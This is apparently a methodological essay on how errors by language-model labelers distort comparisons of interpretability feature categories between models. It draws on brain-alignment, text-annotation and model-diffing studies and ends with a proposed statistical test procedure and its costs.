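Suppose a labeler has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97, and safety features make up 5 percent of one model's features and 10 percent of another's. The observed share, true positives plus false positives, is 4 + 2.85 = 6.85 percent in the first model and 8 + 2.7 = 10.7 percent in the second. A true doubling therefore appears as a rise of about 56 percent. In the first model, about 42 percent of the features labeled as safety features are false positives.

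When the error rates are the same for both models, subtracting one observed share from the other gives

$$q_2 - q_1 = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)(p_2-p_1)$$

The labeler's errors shrink the difference, here to 77 percent of its true size. On average, they don't reverse it if the labeler does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

Comparing category shares between models is riskier when the labeler's error rates differ between them. Suppose the true share is 5 percent in both models and sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but specificity is 0.97 for one and 0.95 for the other. The observed shares are then 6.85 and 8.75 percent, a false rise of about 28 percent. If the true share had fallen from 6 to 5 percent, the observed share would still have risen by about 15 percent. Specificity has a large effect because most features lie outside a rare category.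 At a true share of 5 percent, losing two points of specificity adds 1.9 points to the observed share, while losing two points of sensitivity removes only 0.1.

This problem is hard to detect from overall accuracy, since the labeler in the example correctly labels 96 percent of one model's features and 94 percent of the other's. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites similar findings for text labeling, where a model with 95 percent accuracy can still badly bias an estimate if its errors are related to the variables under study. The same could happen with feature labels if a taxonomy written for one model's features fits the other's badly, if one model's features are more polysemantic, or if the labeler is given information about which model each feature came from.

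Researchers can measure these error rates, though few do. Liu and Deng compared their weight-based test for semantic features with labels from a language model that wasn't shown the test's results, and reported sensitivity and specificity. For each layer they examined, they used 1,000 features that met all three of their criteria and 1,000 that met none. This sample excludes borderline features, so the error rates for a whole dictionary would probably be higher.

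### Checks in the brain study

The most direct evidence on feature categories comes from the study of brain activity by Guo and colleagues. At a middle layer of the older model GPT-2 XL, semantic features alone predicted brain activity with an average correlation of 0.285, almost as high as the 0.304 for all features together. They accounted for 4.8 percent of the variance in brain activity over and above every other category, compared with 1.1 percent for syntactic features. The other main result was the correlation of 0.72, mentioned earlier, between predicted and observed brain regions. The study then varied the labels, the taxonomy and the dictionary:

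| Change | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus relabels 200 features | GPT-4's labels | Kappa 0.84 overall, 0.87 for semantic, 0.74 for prediction, 0.68 for "other" |
| Random changes to 5, 10 and 20 percent of labels | 4.8 percent of variance | 4.4, 4.1 and 3.5 percent |
| The same random changes | Match with predicted regions 0.72 | 0.69, 0.66 and 0.58 |
| Only features with GPT-4's confidence above 0.8 | Correlation with brain activity 0.285; match 0.72 | 0.288; 0.71 |
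| Two other ways to divide up meaning | Match 0.72 | 0.61 and 0.54 |
| Dictionaries of about 8,000 to 32,000 features | Correlation with brain activity 0.285 | 0.268 to 0.287 |

Semantic features stayed ahead of the other categories at every level of random error. Claude relabeled too few features to repeat the brain analysis with its labels, so the relabeling measures agreement between labelers, not whether the conclusion holds under Claude's labels. Restricting the analysis to confident labels removes doubtful cases but keeps any mistakes that GPT-4 made confidently.

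Random changes are a mild kind of error because they mostly shrink differences toward zero. Real errors move features into some categories more often than others. For example, human judges moved 14 percent of GPT-4's "prediction" features to "other" but only 1 percent to "lexical". Guo and colleagues say their results are robust to error rates well beyond the 14 percent disagreement they report, but the true disagreement may be 21 percent, as noted earlier, which is slightly above the highest rate they tested.

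The two alternative taxonomies are a harder test. One has seven groups based on 65 attributes of human experience, and the other has four groups based on how people describe things. The match with the predicted regions was weaker under both but still statistically significant.

These conclusions are durable partly because they don't depend on counting features. They depend on what thousands of features can predict together, and the gap between semantic features and the next category is large. The category counts in the same study are less stable. We can see this by applying the human corrections to all the features at this layer, in proportion to GPT-4's shares. This calculation does not appear in the paper:

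| Category | Share according to GPT-4 | Share after human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 41% | 36% |
| Syntactic | 22% | 22% |
| Prediction | 18% | 17% |
| Lexical | 11% | 12% |
| Other | 8% | 14% |

The semantic category's share falls by about an eighth, but it remains the largest category by far. "Other" grows by about 70 percent and overtakes "lexical". GPT-4 labels as semantic 93 percent of the features that humans judged semantic, but it labels as "other" only 36 percent of those they judged "other".

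Changing one definition has a similar effect. The original cutoff for "prediction" features was a correlation of 0.5 with the model's uncertainty. With a cutoff of 0.3, the category's share would be 24 percent, and with 0.7 it would be 11 percent. Someone who used 0.7 for one model and 0.3 for another would see the share more than double even if the models did not differ. Over the same range of cutoffs, the correlation between semantic features and brain activity moved only from 0.278 to 0.291.

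### Why broad categories survive more often

Merging neighboring subcategories removes the mistakes between them. A labeler who puts a feature about grief under social life instead of emotion has still put it under meaning, the broader category that contains both. Large categories also have more true members to outweigh the wrongly assigned ones. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.97, about 5 percent of the features assigned to a category don't belong there if its true share is 40 percent, compared with 79 percent if its true share is 1 percent.

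*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compared three language models as labelers of model-generated text and found that the five most common categories were largely the same for all three. This is reassuring for common topics, but safety audits usually look for rare ones, which this finding doesn't cover.

An overall result can also hold even when the list of features behind it changes. *Less is Enough* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to decide which features of Llama 3.1 8B were relevant to detecting toxic requests. It then found the relevant features that a set of training examples failed to activate, and generated new examples to activate them. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the relevance labels changed the list of missing features considerably (its Jaccard index with the original list was 0.67). A toxicity classifier trained on the resulting data still scored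 59.7, compared with 62.6 for the original labels and 39.0 without the generated examples. The classifier didn't need any particular feature to be on the list, so this result doesn't show that the labels are reliable enough for an auditor who wants to monitor one feature.

Two people checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o mini had selected for three tasks and confirmed 84 to 86 percent as relevant. They did not check the features it had rejected, so we can't tell from this check how many relevant ones it missed. We would need both figures to correct a count of relevant features.

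*Less is Enough* also uses feature counts to compare models. It reports that Mistral 7B activated the most toxicity-related features and Qwen2 7B the fewest explicitly toxic ones, and attributes this to differences in safety training. The label-flipping test concerned the classifier, so we can't use it to judge whether this comparison would hold under different labels. A labeler slightly more inclined to see toxicity in one model's features could produce the same ordering.

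### Labeler choice in text annotation

Social scientists have studied the effect of labeler choice in far more detail, because many of them now use language models to label texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published research. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from human labels.

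Baumann and colleagues put the risk of a wrong conclusion at 31 percent for GPT-4o, the lowest of any model they tested, and 50 percent for the smallest models, close to the 53 percent for random labels. These figures give equal weight to cases where human labels showed a significant difference and cases where they showed none. GPT-4o produced a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in another 4 percent. When a model correctly found a difference and its direction, it misestimated the size by 41 to 77 percent on average, depending on the model.

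The choice of labeler could change almost any conclusion. Among hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94 percent of cases, and at least one produced no significant difference in 99 percent. The 94 percent is partly due to the number of attempts, since each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations, each with some chance of a false positive. With only the seven best models, it fell to 70 percent. Researchers could therefore often get the result they wanted by trying several labelers and reporting one.

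Accurate labels reduced wrong conclusions less than one might expect. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement between human labelers did not predict which tasks were prone to wrong conclusions. Some of these errors are trivial, because a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a changed conclusion. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold but remained substantial far from it.

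Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalyzed a trial of a reading program with 5,494 pupils, in which human scoring of the pupils' essays had given an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the same essays, the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight were positive and significant, but smaller than the human-scored estimate. The model whose scores correlated best with human scores did not give the estimate closest to the human one. In a second reanalysis, of economic news on Russian state television, the direction of the result also depended on the model. Labels from some models reproduced the original finding that officials tend to get credit for good news, while labels from others suggested that officials tend to get blamed for bad news.

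A simulation shows why. Yang and Wang set the true effect of a treatment at 1.0 and compared three imaginary labelers:

| Labeler | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more true cases in the treated group | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more true cases in the untreated group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeler gave the result closest to the truth. This is the same problem as unequal specificity, except that here the labelers' sensitivity differs between the groups.

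Using the largest available model is at best a partial remedy. Baumann and colleagues found that larger models carried less risk within each model family, though with diminishing returns. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reran a published text analysis with many combinations of methods. It found that switching models changed the estimates, but that model size did not correlate with performance.

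We can't apply the 31 percent directly to features. The models that Baumann and colleagues tested are now well behind the best available, and today's would probably make fewer mistakes. Error rates may also be more similar between two models' features labeled with the same prompt than between, for example, two political parties' manifestos. But feature labels are likely to be worse in other respects. A text annotator reads the whole item, while a feature labeler reads a few selected passages or only another model's summary of them. Text annotations can also be checked against human labels. Finally, researchers usually have thousands of texts, but a crosscoder comparison may have only 100 features per model, so chance differences add to labeling errors.

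The risk also varied with the type of category. It was as low as 5 percent for detecting humor, but with some models it was above 65 percent for identifying ideology or the framing of an issue. Capability categories are probably closer to framing than to humor. The annotation studies therefore give us good reason to expect differences between labelers, but they don't measure how often those differences would change a conclusion about features.

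### Checks that need no taxonomy

A claim about what a model does can be tested without sorting any features into categories. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, mentioned earlier, compared two methods of generating hypotheses about how two models differ, using their answers to the same 1,000 prompts. The simpler method has a language model describe the differences between the answers, then groups the descriptions into hypotheses. The other runs the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and turns the features whose activity differs most into hypotheses. A judge then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which one model's answer shows the behavior more strongly than the other's, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it predicted the right model.

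The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. Both found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, but the sparse autoencoder method described this as more use of the pipe and hyphen characters, which is less useful to most readers. A simple program, whose result doesn't depend on how anyone labels features, then confirmed the difference by finding tables in 0.7 percent of the older version's answers and 13.9 percent of the newer one's.

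Both methods also missed the intended difference in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female, because the assumption rarely affected its answers to these prompts. Access to the model's internals might have revealed it, which is a good reason to keep studying features. Rare differences are also easy to overlook. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of prompts (about 17 of the 500).

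Steering can test flagged features one at a time. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model, screened these features by their labels, and then steered the promising ones. Turning up a feature exclusive to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made the model's answers follow Chinese Communist Party narratives more closely, and turning it down made them follow those narratives less closely, as rated on 30 prompts. Steering had almost no such effect in Llama. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, turning up a feature for copyright refusals made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe.

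Most of the features that looked exclusive to one model did not capture a meaningful difference in behavior. This is a serious problem for category counts, because most of the exclusive features they include would not capture one either. According to the paper, exclusivity concerns how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept. A model with no exclusive safety features could be just as safe as the other.

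Broad features again recurred more consistently than narrow ones when training was repeated. The feature for alignment with the Communist Party appeared in all five crosscoder runs, which varied the random seed and the number of reserved features. Narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three runs.

*Delta-Crosscoder* tested its method on ten models that researchers had trained to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking. It took the three features most specific to each trained model, steered with them and examined the texts that activated them most. It found a feature connected to the quirk in all ten models, while older crosscoders found one in at most six. In most cases only the top-ranked feature had an effect, so steering was needed to narrow down even this short list. A method based directly on activation differences, without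 a dictionary, did about as well overall and better on one type of quirk.

As a control, the study also compared Llama with itself, and every feature's relative strength stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal. Studies that count categories could use a similar control, since any difference they find between a model and itself must come from the method.

### A test procedure

Researchers can combine these checks to test a category-level claim, such as the claim that a training method increased a model's share of safety features.

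1. Before labeling, write down the category, the smallest difference that would matter, the planned labelers and taxonomies, and a prediction about behavior. For example, the trained model should refuse at least 10 percentage points more harmful requests and at most 2 points more harmless ones, and suppressing its safety features should undo most of the change.
2. Mix both models' features in random order and hide which model each came from. Have language models from at least three developers label all of them without access to one another's answers, and compute the difference between the models separately for each labeler.
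3. Repeat the labeling with a second taxonomy, written by someone who has seen neither the first one nor the results. If a language model proposes the categories, give it equal numbers of features from both models.
4. Run a permutation test. Shuffle the model names attached to the features 10,000 times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.
5. Train several dictionaries with different seeds, take a new sample of text for each, and repeat the comparison. Include a comparison of a model with itself.
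6. Have people label a random sample of each model's features, including those that the language models left out of the safety category, and use it to correct the shares.
7. Run the behavioral test from the first step.

In a permutation test on 30 categories, one or two will pass a 5 percent threshold by chance, so a researcher reporting the category with the largest change should compare it with the largest change in each shuffle. If a feature in one model clearly corresponds to one in the other, the shuffle should swap the model names within that pair.

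The number of dictionaries also matters. With three per model, chance alone would make all the shares for one model higher than all those for the other 10 percent of the time, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six dictionaries into two groups of three give that split. With four per model, the chance is 2 in 70, or 2.9 percent.

To correct a share, let $m_i$ be 1 if the language model puts feature $i$ in the category and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human label. With $N$ features in total and a random sample $S$ of $n$ features that people have labeled, the corrected share is

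$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(h_i - m_i)$$

If the language model puts 8.75 percent of features under safety, but in a sample of 400 it puts 35 there and people put only 20, the correction subtracts 15/400, or 3.75 percentage points, leaving 5 percent. Methods of this kind include prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that they depend on how researchers drew the sample, not on assumptions about the model's errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for them.

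Correction removes bias but not uncertainty. With the earlier example's sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.95, the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Using the 400 human labels alone would give 1.1 points, so adding the language model's labels makes the estimate slightly less precise. Giving those labels less weight in the formula can lower the standard error to about 0.9 points. This fits the results of Baumann and colleagues, whose correction methods greatly reduced false positives but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected labels did. They also found that 1,000 human labels alone carried less overall risk than any method that used a language model.

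With three labelers, two taxonomies and four pairs of dictionaries, the procedure gives 24 estimates of the same difference. A researcher should report them all, a practice known as multiverse analysis. The estimates share features and text, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 24 independent studies. If the sign of the difference changes between labelers, the claim has failed. If the sign stays the same but the estimates range from 5 to 60 percent, they support a conclusion about the direction of the difference but not its size.

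### What the test costs and what it can miss

Human labels are a large part of the cost. Guo and colleagues paid two graduate students $25 an hour for about 40 hours each to label 500 features, or $4 per feature. At that rate, labeling 400 features from each of two models would cost $3,200. Many comparisons need more features than that. Even with perfect labels, and treating features as independent draws, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 16 to 21 percent, roughly the reported change for safety in Gemma, requires about 940 features per model. The study reporting that change had about a tenth as many, and a crosscoder may not find 940 exclusive features, whatever the labeling budget.

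Training the dictionary in *Less is Enough* took 4.4 hours on four H100 chips, so training eight dictionaries would take about 35 hours on the same machine. Crosscoders would usually take longer because they process two models. This is a small amount of computing for a company that trains large models, but it may be a burden for an academic group. Running the behavioral test first can save this time, because the work can stop if the predicted change in refusals doesn't appear.

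A claim could pass every step and still be wrong, because all the labelers, human or not, may make the same mistakes. Human labels are also imperfect. In the study of ritual descriptions by Goodall and colleagues, human coders wrongly reported only 4 percent of absent behaviors but missed 51 percent of those that were present. A correction based on such labels would make a rare category look much too small. If the coders missed more in one model than in the other, the correction could also create a false difference between the models.

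Retraining the dictionaries can't recover a concept that they all miss, and counting features ignores how strongly each one affects the model. In the behavioral test, a model might refuse more harmful requests because of features that nobody labeled as safety features, so the prediction also covers suppressing the labeled ones. If suppressing them lowers refusals, they contribute to refusing, but this doesn't show that having more of them made the model safer. Failing the test doesn't prove that training changed nothing, since training may have changed how the model uses features that both versions share.
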